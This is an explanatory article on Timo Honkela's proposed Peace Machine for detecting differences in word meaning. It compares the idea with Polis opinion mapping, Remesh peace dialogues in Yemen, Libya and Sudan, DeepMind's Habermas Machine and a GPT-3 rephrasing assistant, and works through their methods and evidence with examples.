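# Timo Honkela's Peace Machine compared with AI tools for deliberation and consensus

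## What Honkela proposed and how it was meant to work

The Peace Machine is a proposed family of AI tools that would help people understand one another, control their emotions and reach fairer collective decisions. The Finnish computer scientist Timo Honkela described it in his 2017 book *Rauhankone* (Finnish for "peace machine"). It belongs to a wider field of software for deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and one another's views before deciding something together. Other examples are Polis, which maps a group's opinions from its members' votes, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements a whole group might endorse. Honkela thought that people often quarrel, or wrongly believe they have agreed, because they mean different things by the same words, and that a computer could show them where their meanings differ.

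Honkela (1962–2020) came from Kalajoki, on Finland's west coast. By his own account in *Timo Honkela*, a profile on a University of Helsinki site, he studied computer science in Oulu, took a doctorate at Helsinki University of Technology and became a professor of research into digital materials in Helsinki in 2014. That year he learned that he had an incurable brain cancer. According to *Peace Machine*, the book's page on the site of his literary agents, Ahlback Agency, he decided to spend his remaining time on something that would serve the greater good, and so wrote the book. Its subtitle translates as "An AI researcher's testament". The University of Helsinki (2017) noted an Al Jazeera report and a Finnish television interview about the project. The agency has sold rights in Estonia and France. It also offers an English translation but lists no English-language publisher, so English readers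 have to rely on interviews, articles and summaries.

### Language, emotions and society

Honkela sorted his tools into three areas. The summary of the French edition of his book, *Les robots, les hommes et la paix* (2020), lists their aims as increasing understanding between people, calming emotions between communities, and using technology to help promote justice.

Honkela's own field was language. In an interview for the University of Helsinki's *A learning machine as a messenger of peace*, he imagined a machine that listens to and reads everything a person says and writes, and slowly learns the exact meaning that person gives to each word. He explained that when two people disagree about whether something is fair, they may only be attaching different meanings to fairness. With such a model of every speaker, a computer could detect the difference before it led to an argument, or before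 two parties signed an agreement that each read differently. Honkela called the work of finding and talking through such differences meaning negotiation. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* (2020), an essay on how the sciences and humanities differ, he wrote that it is not enough to ask people whether something is just, because the word means something at least slightly different to each of them. He did not conclude from this that anything goes, and thought that methods for comparing meanings let researchers study subjectivity exactly.

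For emotions, Honkela proposed digital personal assistants that would help users communicate and control anger. Slides from a seminar he gave with his Helsinki colleague Kirsti Lonka (Honkela and Lonka, 2019) list parts of the human mind alongside technologies that might model them, including "analysis & modelling of emotions".

For society, he imagined a meeting of a million people, made up of many small local meetings. Computers would join these into one by analysing what people had said in each. *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* (2017), a reader's blog post on the Finnish book, gives the scale as millions or even hundreds of millions of people, with computers working through the "minutes". The language tools would matter here too, because a computer that pooled a million remarks in favour of "fairness" without knowing what each speaker meant by it would report a consensus that might not exist.

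In his foreword to Ahlback Agency's *The Peace Machine*, Pekka Haavisto, later Finland's foreign minister, pictured the machine advising the UN Security Council and as a phone app for everyday quarrels. Honkela was less definite about its final form. He told the University of Helsinki that the machine could have five to seven elements and that the technology for most of them basically existed already. The harder problems were putting it into practice and persuading people to accept it, including the loss of privacy. He expected the project to take about a hundred years.

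### Measuring what people mean

One part of this was already a working method years before the book. Honkela and five colleagues published Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis (GICA) in a technical report in December 2010, and a conference paper on it followed in 2012. Aalto University's *GICA*, the research group's own page, describes two kinds of failure that the method should reveal. In a false agreement, people seem to agree because they use the same words, but they mean different things by them, which hides a difference in opinion or world view. In a false disagreement, people share a view but seem to disagree because they have learned different words for it.

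The first step in GICA is to choose people, words and contexts. A context is a topic or situation in which a word might come up. Each person then rates how strongly each word belongs to each context. Where a questionnaire is impractical, software can extract comparable values from what each person has written or said.

Older statistical methods for studying word meaning use a table with words along one side and documents or contexts along the other. The table doesn't record who used each word, so it combines everyone's usage. GICA adds the person as a third dimension, producing a block with a number for each combination of person, word and context. Most statistical methods need a flat table, so the analyst cuts the block into slices and arranges them side by side or one below another. This is called flattening, and what the analysis can show depends on how it is done. If each row represents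 a person, the analysis groups people who use the whole vocabulary in similar ways, while if each row represents a person paired with a word, it shows which people use a word such as "fairness" in similar ways.

The last step is to draw a map. One technique, multidimensional scaling, draws a dot for each row so that the distances between dots match the distances between rows in the table as closely as possible. Another, the self-organising map, arranges the rows on a grid so that similar rows are in neighbouring cells. Honkela had written his doctoral thesis on using self-organising maps with language.

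In an invented example of the arithmetic, three people rate a word in three contexts, from 1 ("does not belong here") to 5 ("belongs here strongly").

| Person and word | Equal shares | Reward for effort | Care for the needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aino, "fairness" | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben, "fairness" | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chen, "justice" | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. For Aino and Ben that is √(4² + 4² + 2²) = √36 = 6, and the largest possible distance on this scale is about 6.9. If both say "the deal must be fair", they would seem to agree while expecting different deals, which is a false agreement. The distance between Aino's "fairness" and Chen's "justice" is 0. If Aino insists that the deal is a matter of fairness and Chen insists that it is a matter of justice, they have a false disagreement, which they could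 drop once they saw from the table that they mean the same thing.

Honkela's group tried GICA on two sets of data. One was a 2010 survey on wellbeing, which the researchers used to analyse how individuals understood health-related concepts. The other was US presidents' State of the Union addresses to Congress. Here the presidents replaced the survey respondents, and the group drew the values from the texts of the speeches. In both studies the researchers mapped individual differences to look for clusters of people, words and contexts. The studies are good evidence that such differences can be measured from both questionnaires and existing text, though neither study set out to settle a dispute.

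The ratings have two weaknesses. Someone has to choose the contexts, and if Ben thinks of fairness mainly as keeping promises, a table without that column won't capture his meaning. Some people give high marks to everything, and the distance formula will count that habit as a difference in meaning.

Newer methods deal with part of this. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, lets people respond to a word freely, so nobody has to fix the contexts in advance. A language model called a sentence encoder converts each response into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two people is (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is 1 if their vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. The average over all pairs of people measures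 how much the meaning of the word varies in the group. However, the individual numbers in a vector have no readable meaning, whereas Aino and Ben can see from their table that they differ on equal shares.

### Does misunderstanding cause conflict?

The measuring, then, is feasible and now takes fairly few resources. Whether it would bring peace depends on whether a good share of people's conflicts come from differences in meaning that they haven't noticed.

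Durstewitz cites research from 2023 that gives some support to the idea that people haven't noticed these differences. It found that people are largely unaware of how much their concepts differ from other people's. He is careful about the link to conflict, writing only that such variation "could explain" how misunderstandings arise.

In philosophy, Koch (2025) analyses something very close to Honkela's false agreement in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*. One person makes a statement, and the other misunderstands it and believes the misunderstood claim but not the one the speaker meant. In his example, two prime ministers agree that events in a third country "demand a strong signal", but one has economic benefits in mind and the other has sanctions.

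Koch's main point is that people who think they disagree stop and talk, which gives them a fair chance of finding out that the disagreement was only verbal. When people wrongly think they agree, nothing prompts them to ask further questions before they act, so the mistake tends to surface only when one of them does something the other never accepted. Koch makes no claim about which error does more harm overall, since that would take data on how often each occurs. Still, the difference suggests that a Peace Machine would be most useful for checking apparent agreements when people reach them, where it could catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

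The same analysis reveals a gap in GICA. Koch argues that what matters is what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which can differ from how that speaker normally uses the word. In his example, two researchers agree to meet "bi-weekly", one meaning twice a week and the other every second week. Both may know that the word has two senses, so a survey of their general usage could put them at a distance of 0, yet they would still turn up on different days. To catch that error, a machine would have to follow the conversation itself, which is closer to Honkela's idea of a computer that listens all the time than to the method his group had published.

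Although the tool aims at peace, it can start a quarrel by uncovering a false agreement, as well as end one by uncovering a false disagreement. The two prime ministers, for example, began to disagree only when someone asked what the signal would be. It is usually better to have that argument before the sanctions than after, but negotiators sometimes choose a vague word on purpose so that both sides can sign, and a machine that cleared up every ambiguity would take that option away.

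Nivala (2019), in *Onko tekoälyä olemassa?* ("Does artificial intelligence exist?"), compares the Peace Machine with an older promise by the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Leibniz wanted a universal language of concepts and a method of calculating with them, to make reasoning as reliable as arithmetic. He promised that machines would then end Europe's religious wars, because theologians could no longer misunderstand one another. Nivala makes the comparison in passing, in an essay about the many grand promises in the history of computing that nobody kept.

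The comparison is fair as far as the problem goes, but the solutions are nearly opposite. Leibniz wanted to remove variation in meaning by giving everyone the same exact concepts, while Honkela took the variation as permanent and wanted to chart it. Honkela's plan would be much easier for people to adopt, since they could go on speaking as they always have. But neither plan resolves disagreements that remain once people understand each other. A Catholic and a Lutheran could each describe the other's doctrine of the Eucharist accurately and still think it false. The wars were also about territory and which princes would rule it, and a shared understanding of words could not have settled those disputes.

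### Conflicts over interests and power

Many conflicts arise even when people understand each other's words. *Robots will not only wage future wars but also future peace*, a United Nations University article on how the UN could use AI, names water scarcity as a driver of conflict. Two communities can agree on what "water" means and still fight over a well they both need.

Even in the fairness example, Aino and Ben could clear up their misunderstanding and still disagree. Suppose they learn from their table that she means equal shares and he means reward for effort. If Ben did most of the work, he still wants the larger share and she still wants half. Each may have settled on a meaning of "fair" partly because it suits them. If so, the difference in meaning results from the conflict, and clearing it up will not remove the cause.

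Honkela answered that language was only one of the machine's elements. It would also model emotions and use multi-objective optimisation, a family of mathematical methods for choosing among options when several goals compete. The aim was to find solutions that would benefit several parties.

University of Helsinki's *Methods*, a page by a research group on mutual understanding that used GICA, shows how this could work in practice. The group lists GICA next to multi-criteria decision analysis, an established technique for public decisions that affect people with different interests. Analysts and participants first list the goals, criteria and available options. They then score each option by combining measured facts about its performance with each party's judgement of how much the criteria matter relative to one another. The analyst can merge everyone's preferences into a single model, or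 each party can have a separate model, which the parties then compare. The group considers separate models better suited to mutual understanding, because people can see why an option that looks good to them looks bad to someone else.

Suppose two villages share a river, and each scores three plans out of ten. Plan A, the current arrangement, gets 5 from both the upstream and downstream villages. Plan B, with better irrigation, gets 7 from upstream and 6 from downstream. Plan C, a dam, gets 9 from upstream and 3 from downstream. The method shows that both villages should replace A with B, which is very useful if they have been fighting over A for years. It can't be used to decide between B and C, because switching from either plan to the other would help one village and hurt the other. If the upstream village is strong enough to build the dam anyway, it has little reason to use the software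 at all.

So the reply works for conflicts in which the parties have overlooked something better for everyone, but much less well where one side can take what it wants. In the 2020 essay, Honkela also hoped that AI could help to realise the UN's declaration of human rights more widely, but this depends on governments, which can decline to take part.

### What Honkela's group built, and what remains untested

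Nearly all the finished pieces concern language. Besides GICA, Aalto University's list of publications includes a 1993 paper, *Neural nets that discuss*, which gave a general model of communication, and a 2006 simulation of meaning negotiation. Multi-criteria decision analysis was in use well before the book and independently of it. The assistant that calms its user and the meeting of a million people were proposals, and there is no sign that anyone built either to Honkela's design or combined the elements into one machine.

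It also seems that no published experiment has tested the most important claim, that people who see how their meanings differ end up in less conflict. The nearest evidence is a 2015 storytelling study, reported by the University of Helsinki group, in which researchers measured bodily arousal, a sign of stress. When listeners showed by words and gestures that they were on the storyteller's side, the storyteller's arousal fell and the listener's rose. Feeling understood may therefore be calming, though somewhat stressful for the listener. But sympathetic listening is very different from showing two opponents a chart that scores how much their ideas of justice differ.

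A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit pairs of people in a real dispute, show half the pairs a map of their meanings, give the other half the same amount of time to talk, and compare how many pairs settle and how many settlements still hold some months later. They would need to count separately the pairs who believed they agreed until they saw the map.

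## Mapping the opinions of large groups with Polis and digital peace dialogues

Several programs already collect and sort the opinions of thousands of people, though nobody has held Honkela's meeting of a million. The best known program is Polis, an open-source web application from the US-based Computational Democracy Project. In *Polis* (2021), the tool's developers Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues date its initial development to 2012 and its first large test in national policymaking to 2015. In *Computing consensus* (2026), Connor gives 2014 as the founding year. Either way, Polis came after the 2010 GICA report and before Honkela's 2017 book.

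Small and colleagues don't cite Honkela. They relate Polis to older statistical maps of cultural values and of legislators' votes. They also took some inspiration from nonviolent communication, Marshall Rosenberg's method for talking through conflicts. Honkela and Small's group therefore seem to have reached related ideas separately.

### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser starts a Polis conversation with an open question and can add a few statements to get it going. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can add it as a short statement, which Polis sends to others for a vote. Participants can't reply to one another. The developers left out reply threads because threads let individuals pull a discussion off topic. Moderators can remove irrelevant or abusive statements.

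Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

With 100 statements, each participant's votes form a list of 100 numbers, which is too many to plot directly. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which participants differ most. It keeps the top two and plots everyone on a flat map, where people who voted alike appear close together. Filling in missing votes with averages would bunch people with few votes in the middle, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person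 voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would otherwise be.

Next, a clustering method called k-means divides the points on the map into groups of near neighbours. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. The resulting opinion groups are based only on votes, not on age, job or party.

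Polis describes a group using statements that set it apart. If 90% of the group agree with a statement and only 30% of other participants do, the ratio is 3, and the statement is a good candidate for the group's profile.

Polis also shows statements more often if they have support, help to place people on the map or are new. Newness alone multiplies a statement's priority by 81 before anyone has voted on it and by 4 after 15 votes, which gives late statements a chance to catch up in votes.

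### Scoring consensus across groups

If Polis simply ranked statements by total support, a large group could outvote a small one. It therefore has a score called group-informed consensus ("group-aware consensus" in the 2021 paper), which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The votes in the denominator include disagreements and passes. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group counts as two-thirds in favour instead of 100%.

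In this invented case, everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement 2 ranks higher, although ten fewer people agree with it, because most of the small group rejects statement 1.

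Multiplying the groups' support makes the score depend on the number of groups. A statement that 80% of every group accepts scores about 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, so it makes no sense to compare scores from different conversations. Strong support in one group can also make up for weak support in another. Leaving aside the added 1 and 2, support of 100% and 50% gives 0.50, which beats 65% in both groups (0.42). In a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used a stricter rule, among others, that ranks each statement by its support in the least favourable group. This rule would put the 65% statement first. It seems the safer choice where one side's reluctance could prevent an agreement.

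### Taiwan and Bowling Green

Polis had its first big test in vTaiwan, an online consultation process that Taiwanese civic technologists helped set up after the Sunflower Movement, the mass protests of 2014. In 2015, participants discussed whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. Facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, partly through Facebook advertisements. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

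The participants split into pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups, which disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough and whether its drivers were safer. But both groups wanted safety to come first, drivers to have liability insurance and the government to regulate fairly. Wording also made a difference, as the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

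In vTaiwan, the online vote comes first, then face-to-face meetings, then lawmaking. Small and colleagues write that Polis has contributed to national legislation, but they don't trace any particular rule on Uber to the votes, so their paper is much better evidence that Polis can find common ground than that it changed the law.

Ten years later, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what the area should be like in 2050. *We Asked. You answered*, the website with the results, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days, or about 131 votes each. Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026) puts the number of ideas at about 4,000. If all of them went to a vote, the average participant voted on around 3%, and Polis's 2021 method would fill in the other 97% of the votes with averages. Small and colleagues call their own treatment of missing votes somewhat ad hoc. The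 participants were about 5% of the county's population and chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, singled out riverfront redevelopment, which had over 80% positive feedback. Eight groups of volunteers then combined the results with their own ideas. The county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, received nine priority initiatives from the project in April 2026, one of which includes the riverfront. According to the planning commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), staff were still drafting goals for the county's new land-use plan. The votes have reached planning documents, but it is too early to know what the county will build or whether it would have chosen the riverfront anyway.

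### Agreeing with a sentence or with its meaning

Polis and GICA look alike mathematically, since both turn a table of people's responses into a map. But the numbers in GICA represent what people associate with a word, while those in Polis represent only whether people accept a sentence. Small and colleagues stress that Polis does no language processing. It worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, and the same calculations could handle votes on pictures or sound recordings.

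For the same reason, Polis can't detect a false agreement. If Aino and Ben have different ideas of fairness but both agree with "The deal must be fair", the table contains a 1 for each of them, so they appear to agree with each other.

The consensus score may even favour such statements, because groups that read a vague sentence differently are still likely to vote for it. Both sides in Taiwan supported fair regulation, but nobody can tell from the votes what they meant by it. Taxi drivers may have meant that Uber should obey the same rules as taxis, and Uber's supporters may have meant that the rules should stop protecting taxi companies. Liability insurance leaves much less room for different readings, so it is a sounder basis for a rule.

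Participants can fix some of this themselves. If someone adds the statement "Uber should follow every rule that applies to taxis", the votes may split and reveal the difference. But someone has to suspect that difference first, and as Koch argued about verbal agreement in general, people who think they agree have little reason to check.

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, reports a related complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in the Netherlands. His group gave up on Polis after one experiment because the supposed consensus statements were unrelated to one another. He thinks people can reach consensus only by talking in person. Connor argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes, rather than something people achieve through discussion. This objection is strong when an organiser presents the top-scoring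 statements as the public's settled view. It matters less in a process like vTaiwan's, where people meet after the vote and can ask one another what they mean by fair regulation.

### Digital dialogues in conflict zones

Mediators at the United Nations have used another program, Remesh, to bring large numbers of people into peace talks, a purpose closer to Honkela's. CMI, the Helsinki peace foundation of the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, has done the same. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, draw on their own work for both organisations. Most accounts of these dialogues come from people who helped to run them, so reports of success may be biased.

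In a Remesh session, a moderator sends everyone the same question. Participants type their answers anonymously and then vote on a sample of other people's. As Konya and colleagues explain, the software estimates the missing votes and calculates what percentage of each demographic group agrees with each answer. This takes a few minutes, so the moderator can follow up on a surprising result straight away. The organisers choose the groups in advance, for example by age or region, whereas Polis identifies groups from how people vote.

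In June 2020, the UN envoy's office for Yemen (OSESGY) held the first such consultation in an active UN mediation. According to OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020), over 500 Yemenis took part over two days, most of them from civil society organisations. About 57% lived in Yemen, and about a third were women. In October 2020, the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) questioned about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. Its *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) describes another session in January 2021.

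CMI held two dialogues on Sudan in July 2023, three months after war broke out. One was for women's groups and the other for young people and the Resistance Committees, neighbourhood groups that had organised civil disobedience during the revolution of 2018–2019. CMI (2024) reports that 72% of the participants in the women's dialogue were outside Sudan and none were under 25. Some people struggled to connect at all. The dialogues reached people outside the negotiations, but mainly those who had an internet connection and ties to an organisation.

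The Libyan and Sudanese sessions took place in Arabic. Because the big technology companies had neglected many Arabic dialects, the UN worked with universities in Palestine and Lebanon to collect Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic for training AI.

Mediators used the results mostly as evidence of what the public wanted. In Yemen, 99% of participants agreed that paying civil servants' salaries was important and urgent, and the envoy, Martin Griffiths, said that consulting wider groups would inform his office's proposals. Wählisch and Kufus describe how the UN's lead mediator in Libya, Stephanie Williams, took the findings to the negotiating parties and the UN Security Council. In *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya* (Costa, 2025), she says the dialogues helped her counter claims that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections.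 In the January session, 76% of participants favoured national elections on 24 December 2021, but Libya did not hold them on that date. The findings from Sudan informed CMI's own work and were shared with international actors. CMI suggested linking future dialogues to an official peace process.

These numbers are far from a million. Remesh takes up to 1,000 people at a time, and even the virtual dialogues and online surveys that UNSMIL reported in 2026 reached 10,451. Honkela also wanted people to meet locally, but Remesh participants each sit alone with a phone or computer. Wählisch and Kufus argue that this matters because peace dialogues exist largely to build trust and mutual recognition, and that automating this human exchange would undermine it.

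Konya and colleagues combined the voting with more discussion. From April to July 2024, more than 100 peacebuilders took part, whose native languages included Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. A language model turned the answers with the broadest support into joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with them. That is impressive in the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so it is weak evidence about what most Israelis and Palestinians would accept.

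CMI's consultation in Yemen in early 2025 was closer to Honkela's language tools, because the software analysed what people said. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes how political parties nominated 150 young people from 17 of the country's 21 governorates. A WhatsApp chatbot asked them ten open questions about a vision for Yemen that senior party figures had already agreed on. The participants replied in Yemeni Arabic, about 60% of the time by voice message. AI transcribed the recordings and translated the answers into English, and a program called Talk to the City grouped the arguments by theme, with links to the original quotes.

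About 77% of the participants liked the vision overall, but they split almost evenly over whether national reconciliation was still possible and whether democracy or stability should come first. CMI gave the findings to the participants and the party representatives to use in planning how to carry out the vision. Kufus doesn't report any resulting decisions.

When CMI's staff checked the results, they found the software had trouble telling "federalism" from "decentralisation". Participants used the words in different ways, so staff had to work out the meaning from context and correct the categories by hand. In Yemen this is a serious problem, since the national dialogue of 2013–2014 collapsed amid disputes over how to implement federalism and power-sharing. Two young people could both praise federalism while one wanted self-governing regions and the other only stronger local councils. A GICA-style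 table of what each participant meant by "federalism" could have shown the parties where their own members differed.

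## AI mediators that draft and rephrase what people say

An AI mediator is a language model that drafts or rephrases text to help people with different views find common ground or understand one another. It plays a larger part in a discussion than software that sorts votes or comments.

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement for people to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and tested it with the help of 5,734 people in the UK, as they report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

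The paper's main reference list doesn't include Honkela. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment of the system's prospects by several of the same researchers, doesn't cite him either. Tessler and Bakker gave a talk in Boston in February 2025 under a title very like Honkela's. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since the GovLab's report on the talk, *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), doesn't mention him.

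### One round of the Habermas Machine

A group, usually of five, gets a question such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually gave reasons.

The opinions go to two language models, both versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) that the researchers had trained further. The larger model, trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, writes 16 candidate group statements. The smaller one, called a personalised reward model, was trained on earlier participants' rankings of statements. It uses each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate. The machine uses these predictions to rank the 16 statements for each member of the group, then combines the rankings in a vote count to pick a winner.

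The machine repeats this process to produce several winning drafts. Participants then rank the drafts themselves, and the same counting method picks one. Everyone writes a critique of the chosen draft, again in private. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the chosen draft to write revised statements, and participants rank those too. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

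### How the vote count works

Suppose there are only three candidates, A, B and C, and five people rank them like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The method therefore favours a compromise that most people can accept over a statement that some love and others reject.

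Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no candidate beats all the others. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins from one candidate to another by the weakest win in each chain. If a language model writes the candidates and produces two near-copies of B, the method also keeps them from splitting B's support and letting A or C win.

Other methods can give a different result from the same rankings. Many ranked-choice elections first eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, which here would be B. A would then beat C 3 to 2. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a related objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. People who think a computer has simply found their common ground may not realise that another reasonable rule could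 have produced a different result.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel, so someone who can barely tolerate B counts the same as someone who is happy with it. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, used predicted scores instead, and could either add them up or use only the least satisfied person's score. In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues explain that scores rely on the doubtful assumption that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate.

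### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

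That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the test left out the critique stage. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

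The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether this was simply because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, who all wrote critiques and then compared statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. The groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

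### Changes in agreement

The researchers also asked participants for their own positions before and after the discussions. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to this happening in about one of every five discussions.

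In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Opinions did converge in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

The machine gave minorities some extra influence over the wording. To measure this, the researchers used a sentence encoder, the same kind of model that Durstewitz used for concepts, and drew a line in its space from "no" to "yes" on each question. They then estimated how far each group statement leaned towards the minority's opinions. On a scale from 0 (the majority's average opinion) to 1 (the minority's), the first statements were at about 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, 29%. After the critiques, the statements were at about 0.36.

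The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the position. The revised text moved towards the minority, but people more often moved towards the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% of cases and the minority in 20–26%.

### The trial with a representative sample

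Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for such assemblies, helped the researchers find a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Group agreement rose about as much as before.

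All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
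| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was much stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change at all. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction in which people's views changed, which counts against a biased model having pushed them. But the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, and it skipped the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

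### What is missing from the exercise

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments talk only to the machine, never to one another, much as parties in some negotiations sit in separate rooms while a mediator goes back and forth. This protects shy people from dominant ones, but it removes tone of voice, body language and the chance to form a relationship. At the Boston talk, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative". In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Sætra argues that AI should support deliberation in ways that strengthen its human and relational side.

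The researchers also measured agreement straight after the last discussion. The paper reports no later follow-up, so it is unclear whether people kept their new views for a week, or long enough to affect a vote. The participants had no stake in the outcome, and the researchers had screened the questions to avoid offensive or harmful arguments.

From Honkela's point of view, the machine's most important gap is that it is designed to find statements people endorse and, like Polis, doesn't check for false agreements. Its reward model may predict everyone's rankings perfectly even if they read the statement in different ways. The machine does have more information than Polis, because people write their reasons as well as voting, and they can use a critique to ask what a word such as "fair" means.

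In the 2026 assessment, the researchers describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it, and they don't claim that endorsement means full agreement. A useful statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement would be closer to Honkela's aim than a compromise, if the machine had identified the disagreement correctly.

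### Rephrasing messages so that people feel understood

An earlier experiment came closer to Honkela's personal assistants. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model. At every other turn, the assistant paused that person's message and suggested three new versions. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The sender could choose a suggestion, edit it or send the original. Senders accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

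People whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on a scale that included feeling heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents and let them make their case, or about 6 points higher in chats that ran to full length. People who used the assistant also became more willing to respect opponents, but they didn't feel better understood, since no one was rephrasing the messages they received.

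Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the chats, and the assistant made no difference to that. This is close to what Honkela hoped for, since people felt better understood and nobody had to give up a position. However, the study measured whether people felt understood, and a well-worded message can make them feel that way even if its sender has understood nothing. GPT-3 wrote the restatements, and the sender only had to click on one. Restating is still the most promising of the three techniques for Honkela's purpose, because a partner who reads an inaccurate restatement can correct it. The effects were also no longer detectable when Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again nearly three months later.

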